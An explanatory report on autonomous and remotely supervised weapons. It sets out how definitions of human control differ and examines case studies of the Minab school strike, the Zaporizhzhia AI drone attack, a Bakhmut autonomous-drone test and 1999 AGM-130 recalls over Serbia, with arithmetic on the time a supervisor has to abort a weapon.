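# Pre-programmed and Remotely Supervised Weapons: What Goes Wrong When No One Can Step In

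## Pre-programmed, supervised and remotely piloted weapons: what the words mean

Most weapons strike some time after a person sets them going. The delay is a fraction of a second for a rifle bullet, but a cruise missile can fly for an hour, some drones can circle for longer, and a sea mine can stay in place for years. In that time a bus may pull up beside the target, a ceasefire may begin, or a sensor may fail. With some weapons, a person connected by radio, satellite or cable can notice such changes and call off the attack, but with others nobody can. The question is how much this difference matters for safety.

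Diplomats, lawyers and engineers have argued over versions of this problem for more than a decade, mostly under the unhelpful heading of "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's drive to put artificial intelligence into weapons has exposed how little agreement there is on what the term means. Much of the confusion comes from treating two separate questions as one.

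### Who picks the target, and who can step in

| | Someone can step in after launch | Nobody can step in after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A person picks the target** | A remotely piloted drone, which its pilot can turn back | The HARM anti-radar missile, which a crew fires at a particular radar |
| **The weapon picks the target** | A ship's close-in defence gun, which fires on incoming missiles while an operator watches | The Harpy, which circles a wide area looking for radars and which its operators may be unable to recall |

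The piloted drone and the Harpy cause little confusion. The other two cells cause most of it.

People choose the target of a missile sent to a set of map coordinates, perhaps after weeks of study, and nothing aboard the missile can change their choice. But if it has no receiver for new orders, they cannot stop or redirect it after launch, even if they learn ten minutes later that families are sheltering in the building. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions, works similarly. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) describes it as a fire-and-forget weapon that needs nothing more from its operator once it is in the air and flies for about four and a half minutes. If the first shot goes wrong, the crew can only hold back the next one.

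Close-in guns shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to aim at, so software picks the target, but an operator can cancel or suspend the firing. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception.

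A weapon can also change columns during use. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which runs unsupervised while the owner is out. If it is connected to the internet, the owner supervises it for as long as they check it and can change the setting remotely. Similarly, a piloted drone moves to the right-hand column when an enemy jams its radio link, and stays there until the link returns.

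### Two senses of "pre-programmed"

Before a pre-programmed weapon is launched, people set either its target or the rule it will use to choose one. Which of the two they set affects what the operator knows when firing.

If the operators choose a fixed location, they know where the weapon will strike and roughly when, but they can't be sure what will be there when it arrives.

If planners give the weapon a description of its target, they know what sort of object it will attack, but not exactly which one, where or when. Specialists call the stored description a target profile. It may be a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal, which the weapon compares with what its sensors pick up. Some profiles are very crude, and a landmine's is little more than a weight. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, covers attacks of this kind, in which planners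 "do not stipulate specific times and places" and nobody evaluates the sensor data before the weapon strikes.

A weapon can carry a target profile without being the one that selects the target. The HARM and the Harpy both look for radar emissions, and Scharre notes that they could in principle use the same seeker and algorithm, but they differ in how far and how long they can search. The HARM can search only a small area for a short time, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. If the crew does this properly, the seeker will come across only that radar. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a general idea of where radars might be.

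In some attacks, operators send a weapon to a set place, where its software picks out a target that fits a set description. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software then appeared to pick out the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks, by visual recognition. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

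### Semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation

Scharre sorts machines by what a person can do while the machine works:

- In semi-autonomous operation the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen or approved.
- In supervised autonomous operation the machine, once activated, carries on under a person's eye unless that person halts it. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while someone watches and can stop it.
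- In fully autonomous operation nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no one able to step in during the attack.

A human approves each shot from a semi-autonomous weapon before it is fired, but that approval gives no control over a shot already in the air. Scharre classifies the HARM as semi-autonomous even though the missile flies on alone, because its narrow field of view and short flight confine it, in proper use, to the particular radar its operator intended. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether anyone can stop the weapon. "Supervised" is a better guide, though an imperfect one, because signals take time to travel and a supervisor needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do.

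The categories also don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A mine is one of the simplest weapons and is fully autonomous, while an advanced drone that needs human permission before each shot is semi-autonomous. Scharre observes that in ordinary speech people tend to call simple devices "automatic," complicated rule-following ones "automated," and those that learn or adapt "autonomous," so two people can agree on everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

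A remotely piloted weapon, which some writers call teleoperated, is one that a person steers over a radio, satellite or cable link. It still counts as remotely piloted if software steadies it or helps identify objects on the screen, as long as the person keeps control of the weapon and of the decision to strike. The link also allows recall, which here means any command sent after launch that prevents an attack, whether by ordering the weapon to abort, change course, return or self-destruct. A timer that destroys the weapon after a set period is not a form of recall, because nobody sends a command. Designers must also decide what the weapon will do if the link fails, which engineers call its lost-link behaviour.

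Last-mile autonomy falls between piloting and full autonomy. Software guides the weapon through the final seconds of an attack on a target a person has already picked. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June 2026 that its newer interceptor drones work much like this against incoming attack drones. The operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor can then guide itself in. The term doesn't specify whether the operator can still break off the attack during those final seconds, which depends on the design.

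Officials and journalists often use "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous operation, "on the loop" for supervised and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous. Scharre uses these phrases too, but their meaning varies from speaker to speaker, and Outlook India points out that they are not agreed legal classes. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons never contained the words "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the policy's latest revision.

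US targeting doctrine does use the phrase "human in the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes the revised text, which describes current systems of this kind as ones "in which a human initiates actions". Read literally, that would cover the Harpy, because a soldier launches it, yet Scharre puts the Harpy at the opposite end of the scale.

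### The American and Red Cross definitions

The most widely cited official definition is in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in weapons. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed so that people can override them.

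A semi-autonomous system, by contrast, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. These categories are similar to Scharre's, which is unsurprising because he led the working group that drafted the directive's first version in 2012, as his think tank noted when it published his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

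The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". By this it means that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The definition covers mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns and the active protection systems that defend vehicles against incoming projectiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already defined.

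The two definitions differ at the edges, most clearly on mines, which the Department of Defense leaves out of its directive along with unguided munitions and those that an operator guides by hand. But both depend on who picks the target, not on whether anyone can stop the attack. Both therefore count a ship's gun as autonomous even with an attentive operator beside the off switch, but not a missile flying to fixed coordinates that no one can recall.

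The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks of a hurried revision. No treaty provides a common definition. In November 2026, states gave themselves two years to draw up an international instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

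### Failure, unintended engagement and risk

Scharre describes two ways people keep control of a machine. They can predict how it will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and so keep it out of situations it cannot handle. They can also correct it when it goes wrong. If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, people can control it only through prediction.

Scharre defines failure as the loss of that control, when the system no longer behaves as its operator intended. A weapon can fail in this sense even when it runs exactly as programmed, if the program does not suit the situation. The Department of Defense similarly defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include software errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

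Many failures hurt no one, as when a missile drops into the sea. The most important kind for this report is the unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. When the victims are their own or allied forces, soldiers call it fratricide. The American definition also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow, so a weapon can hit the object its operators chose and still produce an unintended engagement. In the October 2025 version of its paper, the ICRC warned that a person or object nobody meant to attack can trigger a strike by a weapon that searches for targets by profile, and that this danger may grow as the surroundings become more complex.

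Risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does, so a weapon that fails less often can still be more dangerous. Suppose one weapon errs in 1 attack out of 100 and hits one wrong object each time, while another errs in 1 out of 1,000 but hits twenty wrong objects before it stops. Over a thousand attacks, the first hits ten wrong objects on average and the second hits twenty, in rare failures that a short trial would probably miss. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition.

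Experts disagree about how much human control lowers this risk. Scharre argues that a person who can step in is a necessary safeguard, because that person can limit the damage even if they don't prevent the first error. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom he cites, has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties compared with human soldiers. Others doubt that supervision helps much in practice, and Scharre partly agrees. He writes that a passenger who is allowed to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed has "merely the illusion of control".

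## How a pre-programmed weapon carries out an attack and where it goes wrong

A pre-programmed attack follows fixed steps. People load the target data and the limits of the mission, such as the area the weapon may search. The weapon then travels to that area, looks for something to attack, compares what its sensors detect with its stored target profile, and strikes. A missile sent to map coordinates may do no searching or matching, so it depends even more on the data its planners loaded. Each step has its own typical fault, and an early fault usually carries through to the end because the later steps don't check the earlier ones.

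Three recent cases cover most of this sequence. Journalists and investigators have described two attacks from 2026 in some detail: an American missile strike on a school in Iran and the Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. There is much less evidence about the third case, a Ukrainian battlefield test near Bakhmut.

### Loading the target data: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. Iranian state media reported that at least 168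 children and 14 teachers died.

The missiles apparently went where planners had sent them, but the target record was wrong. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026) examined satellite images of the site. In 2013 the school and the base formed one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025, about two months before the strike, dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing. Yet US Central Command, which carried out the attack, created the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings.

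At least one American analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019. The system the analyst used was not connected to the main intelligence database that planners use for targeting, so the site remained listed as a Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, adds that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images, which show the school's walls and entrances complete by 2017 and play markings on the ground in 2018. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

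Planners had further chances to catch the mistake, but they were working very fast. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Staff used to need hours to draw up a list of proposed targets, but before this campaign they did much of that work in minutes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program that combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

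Three people gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". In the other account, staff trusted a warning that did not exist. Both accounts can be true if the sources were talking about different software.

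The Pentagon had also cut the teams that looked for civilians. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. These reviews map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. They were never mandatory, but they had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that operations often rely on outdated imagery, but the first images a targeter receives are "just the start" of the work.

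A person with a recent photograph could therefore have prevented the strike before launch, and several people were in a position to ask for one. It is less clear that someone watching the missiles in flight could have done so. A crew that can turn a missile back still needs a reason to, and the database described the building as a Guard facility. If the radio link reported only the missile's position, the crew would have seen it flying as planned. To catch the error and stop the strike at that stage, someone would have needed a live picture of the site, time to study it and the authority to call off the strike.

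Arab News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said of its use of AI that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People reviewed the Minab target too, but apparently none of them compared the record with how the place looked at the time. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) had made the point about precautions in March, when the first findings leaked.

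Most of what is known about the process from the inside comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon's own investigation had been nearly complete for months when, in October, advisers to the defence secretary told staff that it would not be released until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The satellite pictures are firmer evidence because outsiders can check them, and they establish that the record was years out of date.

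### Finding the way

Once in the air, a weapon with no operator has to work out its own position. Many use satellite navigation, but Ukraine and Russia both disrupt its signals. Russia's V2U attack drone instead compares live camera images with terrain photographs its crew loaded beforehand, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian specialists found similar terrain images in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

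The typical fault at this step is a wrong position or a blocked path. The weapon may drift off its route if the ground no longer resembles the stored pictures, or fly into a tall building that the route doesn't account for. Both can happen even when the stored target is correct.

This is the kind of fault a supervisor has the best chance of catching because, unlike the error at Minab, it tends to show up on a map or video screen as it happens. The supervisor doesn't need to know anything about the target to see that a drone is over the wrong town or heading for a wall. The time to respond ranges from minutes, if the drone is slowly drifting off course, to a second or two, if it is about to hit a building.

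Russia deliberately gave up this safeguard in one version of its Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary Molniya needs an operator and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the AI version has no control antenna, only a camera and a computer that handles the navigation, the search and the final dive. Ukrainian forces therefore have no control link to jam and no radio signal to detect, but Russian forces also have no way to correct the drone after launch.

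Jamming pushes designers to stop using radio, but they can do that and still keep an operator in control. The same article reports that Russia is already testing a Molniya that trails a glass fibre back to its operator and would emit no radio signal.

### Searching an area: the Bakhmut test

The area a weapon may search matters a great deal when it looks for its own targets, as the contrast between the HARM and the Harpy showed. The typical fault at this step is that the wrong people or objects are inside that area.

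In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told journalists at a Ukrainian embassy event that his aircraft had already hunted Russian soldiers with nobody in control. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that ten quadcopters took about ten minutes to fly three to five kilometres to a set stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out. The operators saw no video and could not intervene.

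AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying of the method, "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and one wrecked truck.

This is weak evidence for what the machines did. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* points out that no footage of the attack or other direct proof has appeared, and the company inferred the result from a later inspection. Artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers and destroy trucks at the front, so a body in the search area does not show which weapon was responsible. Even if the autonomous drones caused all the damage, ten of them account for about three known victims and vehicles. Several may have hit the same target, crashed, or found nothing, and their operators could not tell without a video link.

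The date is uncertain too. AvBrief puts the trial in 2024, which fits Kokhanovskyy's remark that it happened "two years ago". But the Ukrainian accounts place it during a counter-offensive, and Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller operation, or misremembered the year.

Accounts of its purpose also differ. Kokhanovskyy presented it as a one-off trial. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report that Ukrainian forces used the drones to find and attack targets, which sounds more like an ordinary combat mission. The two accounts are compatible, since the company apparently tested the drones on real enemy soldiers.

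It is also unclear why nobody repeated the test. Glavcom attributes this to a Ukrainian defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, summarising an article in Ars Technica, adds practical reasons. Sending drones to attack anything in an area takes careful planning and risks killing friendly troops or civilians, and nobody has shown how the method compares with piloted drones.

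Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the answer, because he now works on automatic interception of Russian drones. Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm these attacks, and he said that the authorities were discussing with arms companies whether to loosen the restrictions. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer with no part in the trial, said that his own unit always keeps an operator involved. But Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the armed forces were testing systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer*. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

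A person watching would probably have been most useful once the attack reached the target area at Bakhmut. With a clear picture, an operator can recognise an ambulance, a surrendering soldier or a friendly patrol in the zone and break off. With no one watching, the company had to anticipate all of these before take-off. It may have chosen a stretch of front where everyone present was an enemy soldier, and if so, it lost little by not watching. But the safety of the mission then depended on the choice of area and on nobody else entering it in the minutes after launch.

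### Matching and striking: Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The operators in the Russian attack set a narrower task. On the evening of 6 July, they sent a small fixed-wing drone and about five others into Zaporizhzhia, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None of the drones transmitted radio signals. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives the fullest account in English outside The New York Times, which published its investigation on 24 August. According to the Hindustan Times article, the small drone missed the propane tanks that its software had probably chosen, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

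RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) carried the first official account that night. Regional authorities said that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people, wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy, and damaging cars. The death toll later rose to three. The authorities didn't mention artificial intelligence, but Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that three days earlier Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on radio technology, had warned that Russia was using the autonomous Molniya over the city in large numbers.

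### Who established what

The Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators behind the claim that the drone chose its own target pointed to several things:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator.
- Some of them contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that hobbyists and students can buy for a few hundred dollars.
- The module was not encrypted, so specialists could open the files on it, which included pictures of the terrain.
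- The code specified what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, and propane tanks were among them.

Of these observations, only the recognition code supports the claim that the software picked the object. A missing antenna suggests only that nobody was steering. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without one could be following a route that its crew had programmed. Such a drone would need terrain pictures for navigation, and a cheap computer can do many jobs.

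New York Times journalists checked part of this. They saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product, but said it does not sell them in Russia. Meduza notes, however, that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders have therefore confirmed that Russia was flying drones with this hardware over the city, but they depend on Ukrainian officials for what software the fatal one carried.

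Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgement as conditional on the findings holding up, which seems right. The Ukrainian explanation fits the evidence well, and no other published account explains the recognition code. But it comes from one side in a war, and nobody independent has examined the decisive piece of evidence.

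### What the software was matching

This kind of recognition program learns categories such as "truck" or "fuel tank" from thousands of labelled pictures. It then searches the camera image for anything similar enough and steers towards it. The training is finished before launch, and Homeland Security News Wire stresses that neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian drones were learning in the field. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia system as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. The drone therefore belongs with older pre-programmed weapons, although reports called it an AI weapon.

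The program may accept something that only resembles the profile, such as a water tank in place of a propane tank, or fail to recognise something that does match. People in Zaporizhzhia are trying to cause the second mistake by stretching plastic sheets at an angle over their gas tanks so that cameras don't recognise the shape, according to 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. It is hard to establish how often learned recognition errs outside its training conditions, for reasons discussed under testing.

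An attack can also be wrong when the match is correct, because a profile describes an object but not its surroundings. The drone's software had apparently learned what a propane tank looks like, and a tank looks much the same with a family beside it as it does alone. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner made a related point, according to 24ur, that a human pilot, unlike an algorithm, can hesitate or decide otherwise at the last moment.

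Someone watching the video could catch both kinds of error if the picture is good enough and they look at more than the crosshairs. Most AI-guided drones in this war have only last-mile autonomy, so the person watching still marks the target. At Zaporizhzhia, nobody marked a target or saw the video.

### Which fault killed the three civilians

The recognition software probably worked correctly. Nothing in the reports suggests that it mistook the apartment building for a fuel tank. But the evidence covers only what the drone had been trained to find, and no one has published a record of what its camera matched in the last seconds. The drone never reached its target, so the damage doesn't show whether the software worked either.

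The drone's navigation clearly failed. According to Ukrainian findings summarised by The Insider, it could not get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. A pilot with a working video link might have steered past the building, but the drone would then have dived at propane tanks on a site where, according to the regional authorities, there were cars and people. A successful attack could easily have killed three or more people. The navigation error determined which civilians died, but civilians would have been in danger even if the drone had flown perfectly.

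The Zaporizhzhia operators' decision to attack a petrol station was part of a pattern. The Center for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates war crimes, counted 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). On 3 July, a Geran drone weighing about 200 kilograms hit the roof of a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, and injured six people. The defence expert Viktor Kevliuk told the newspaper that the campaign was aimed mainly at civilians, to disrupt daily life and restrict fuel supplies near the front.

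Russia could argue that the stations have a military use, because Ukrainian troops do refuel at them. According to Russian media, Ukraine's forces attacked 19 stations in Russia's Belgorod region over five days in late July, and a former Ukrainian security officer defended those strikes on the same ground. But military use of some stations doesn't make every station a lawful target at all times, regardless of who is there. Someone has to know who is there to judge whether a strike is lawful, and an operator who launches a drone with no video link at a busy civilian site has accepted that they won't know.

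The human decision therefore looks like the main fault. It came first, it put civilians at risk whatever the drone did next, and the same campaign caused similar harm elsewhere. The decision also makes "unintended engagement" an awkward description. The drone hit something its operators had not chosen, but if Kevliuk is right about the campaign's aim, harm to civilians was part of the purpose.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that international criminal law usually looks for intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. The argument is stronger for a mission like the one near Bakhmut, where operators marked out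 an area and left the rest to software. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose the place as well as the target category, and they could easily have foreseen that people would be at a petrol station in a city.

Reisner's point about hesitation suggests that some pilots would have behaved differently, but the wider record of the war is discouraging. Short-range drones killed 111 people and injured 710 in front-line areas of Ukraine in July 2026, the highest monthly toll from such weapons since the full-scale invasion began, according to UN figures in Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026). Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine, described short-range drones as weapons whose operator "can see the target in real time" in the UN Geneva briefing *the deepening impact on civilians of the war in Ukraine*.

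A live picture does not protect civilians from an operator who means to hit them or doesn't much care whether they are hit. It can help an operator who wants to spare them, but casualty figures can't be used to measure how often it does, because an attack that a pilot calls off causes no casualties.

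## How remote supervision and recall work and where they break

Calling off an attack already under way takes several steps. The weapon's sensors collect information about the place it is approaching, and a radio, satellite or cable link sends it to a person, who interprets it and decides what to do. That person sends an order back over the link, and the weapon carries it out. If any step fails or takes too long, the attack goes ahead.

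An American crew over Serbia completed this loop just in time in 1999.

### The church in Serbia, 17 April 1999

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E strike aircraft had orders to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon with an infrared sensor in its nose, towards coordinates from the campaign's operations centre. The aircraft's weapons officer watched the sensor's picture and flew the weapon by remote control. In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), Colonel Mike Pietrucha describes the cockpit tape, which he and other aircrew reviewed afterwards.

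Twelve seconds before impact, the crew still had not found the radar, but the picture became clear enough to show a tall shape. They took it for a tower, then recognised it as a church, and searched the frame for anything else. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer said, "I'm ditching in this field," and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. The reviewers could not positively identify a radar on the tape, but they could clearly see the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

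Either the planners had the wrong location or the radar had driven away. This was the same kind of error as at Minab, but over Serbia someone looked at the target location before the warhead reached it.

Pietrucha was arguing that air forces still need crews in their fighters, and one tape can't show how often a crew's steering spared civilians. Outsiders couldn't work out a rate either because, as DeeDee Doke reported during the campaign, the US Air Force would not say how many AGM-130s it had dropped. Crews spared civilians again two weeks later, when Pietrucha led four aircraft whose crews found a church in their sights and ditched their weapons. The crews of another four aircraft on the same mission found a private car and a busload of nuns, and took their bombs home. He credits the earlier tape with making the crews more alert.

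### Three jobs for one person

Scharre retells the story to separate three jobs that the weapons officer was doing at once. As essential operator, the officer steered the AGM-130, which would have been inaccurate on its own. As moral agent, the officer judged whether the strike was worth its likely harm, and decided that destroying a radar did not justify harming what looked like a church. As fail-safe, the officer watched for anything that differed from the plan and was able to stop the attack.

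Software can steer a weapon, often better than a person can, so a bomb that guides itself by satellite needs no operator to reach its target. Scharre argues that its crew could still make moral judgements and respond to situations that nobody planned for, if the bomb could receive an abort order and the crew could see the target area just before impact. He expects those two jobs to be far harder to automate than steering.

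In practice, steering a weapon and watching for mistakes are harder to separate. The 1999 crew had to watch the picture closely because the weapon would have missed otherwise. Once software does the steering, the camera, the link and the person at the screen serve only to catch mistakes, and a military under pressure can remove all three without losing accuracy.

Militaries sometimes assign a person whose only job is to catch mistakes. The American C-RAM system defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortar shells. Its radars and software find the incoming rounds, aim the gun and mark off a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to allow the shot. Scharre recommends this arrangement, but it is easier to maintain on a base than for a small drone many kilometres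 behind enemy lines.

### What a recall order can do

The 1999 crew recalled their weapon by ditching it in a field. Engineers can build in other ways to recall a weapon, and each has its own requirements:

| Order | What the weapon then does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off the attack or stops firing | The weapon has not yet committed itself to the target |
| Redirect | Heads for a different place, if need be an empty one | It can still steer, and somewhere harmless is within reach |
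| Return | Flies back and lands | It has enough fuel, working navigation and a way to land |
| Self-destruct | Blows up in flight | The destruct circuit works and nobody is underneath |

The options for aborting an attack depend mostly on the kind of weapon. A gun can stop firing, and a drone that is still circling can break off and try again later. A falling bomb has to land somewhere, so the only useful way to abort is to redirect it. According to Doke, the AGM-130 used satellite coordinates, but an officer could redirect it in mid-course by sending new target information over a data link. The HARM anti-radar missile offers none of these options.

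Bringing a weapon back was difficult at first. In 1954 and 1955 the American company Northrop launched 11 supposedly recoverable test models of the Snark, an early long-range cruise missile, and recovered none of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004). Remotely piloted aircraft now land routinely. Designers of single-use weapons have less reason to pay for landing equipment, so those weapons are more likely to be redirected or to self-destruct than to return.

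The crew of a warship or an air-defence battery can also walk over and disable the weapon by hand. Scharre considers this important because a distant supervisor can act only through software, so a single fault or an intruder in the network could both start a wrongful attack and block the order to stop it.

### How long a supervisor has

The time available for recall comes down to a subtraction:

*Time left = (recognition distance ÷ speed) − link delay − decision time*

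Recognition distance is how far the weapon is from the target when the picture first shows something that would change the supervisor's mind. Link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor plus the time the order takes to reach the weapon.

Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second, and its supervisor can recognise a problem when it is 500 metres from its target. The drone will reach the target in 12.5 seconds. Pietrucha puts the lag on remotely piloted aircraft at up to three seconds. With the full lag and another three seconds for the supervisor to decide, the order arrives with 6.5 seconds left and the drone still 260 metres from the target, which is probably enough to turn away.

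A missile at 240 metres per second covers the same 500 metres in about two seconds. With the same six seconds of delay, it would hit the target about four seconds before the order arrived. Removing the link delay would not help, because the three seconds of thinking alone are longer than the flight. The supervisor would have to recognise the problem from more than 1,440 metres away, which would require a much better camera or another aircraft already watching the target. For the slower drone, the minimum is 240 metres. The real minimums are longer because the weapon also needs time to turn.

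The crew over Serbia took nine seconds to recognise the problem and make a decision, which left three seconds before impact. They were controlling the weapon from an aircraft in the same operation. If they had been using a link with a three-second lag and had taken just as long to decide, their order would have reached the weapon as it hit the church.

Five days earlier, on 12 April 1999, a NATO crew ran out of time and its remotely controlled bomb hit a passenger train crossing a bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reported that at least ten people died. Serbia's Ministry of Defence says that investigators identified 15 of the dead, and assumes that more than 50 passengers died. The ministry names the weapon as an AGM-130 fired from an F-15E, the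 same combination as in the church case, while the committee describes laser-guided bombs.

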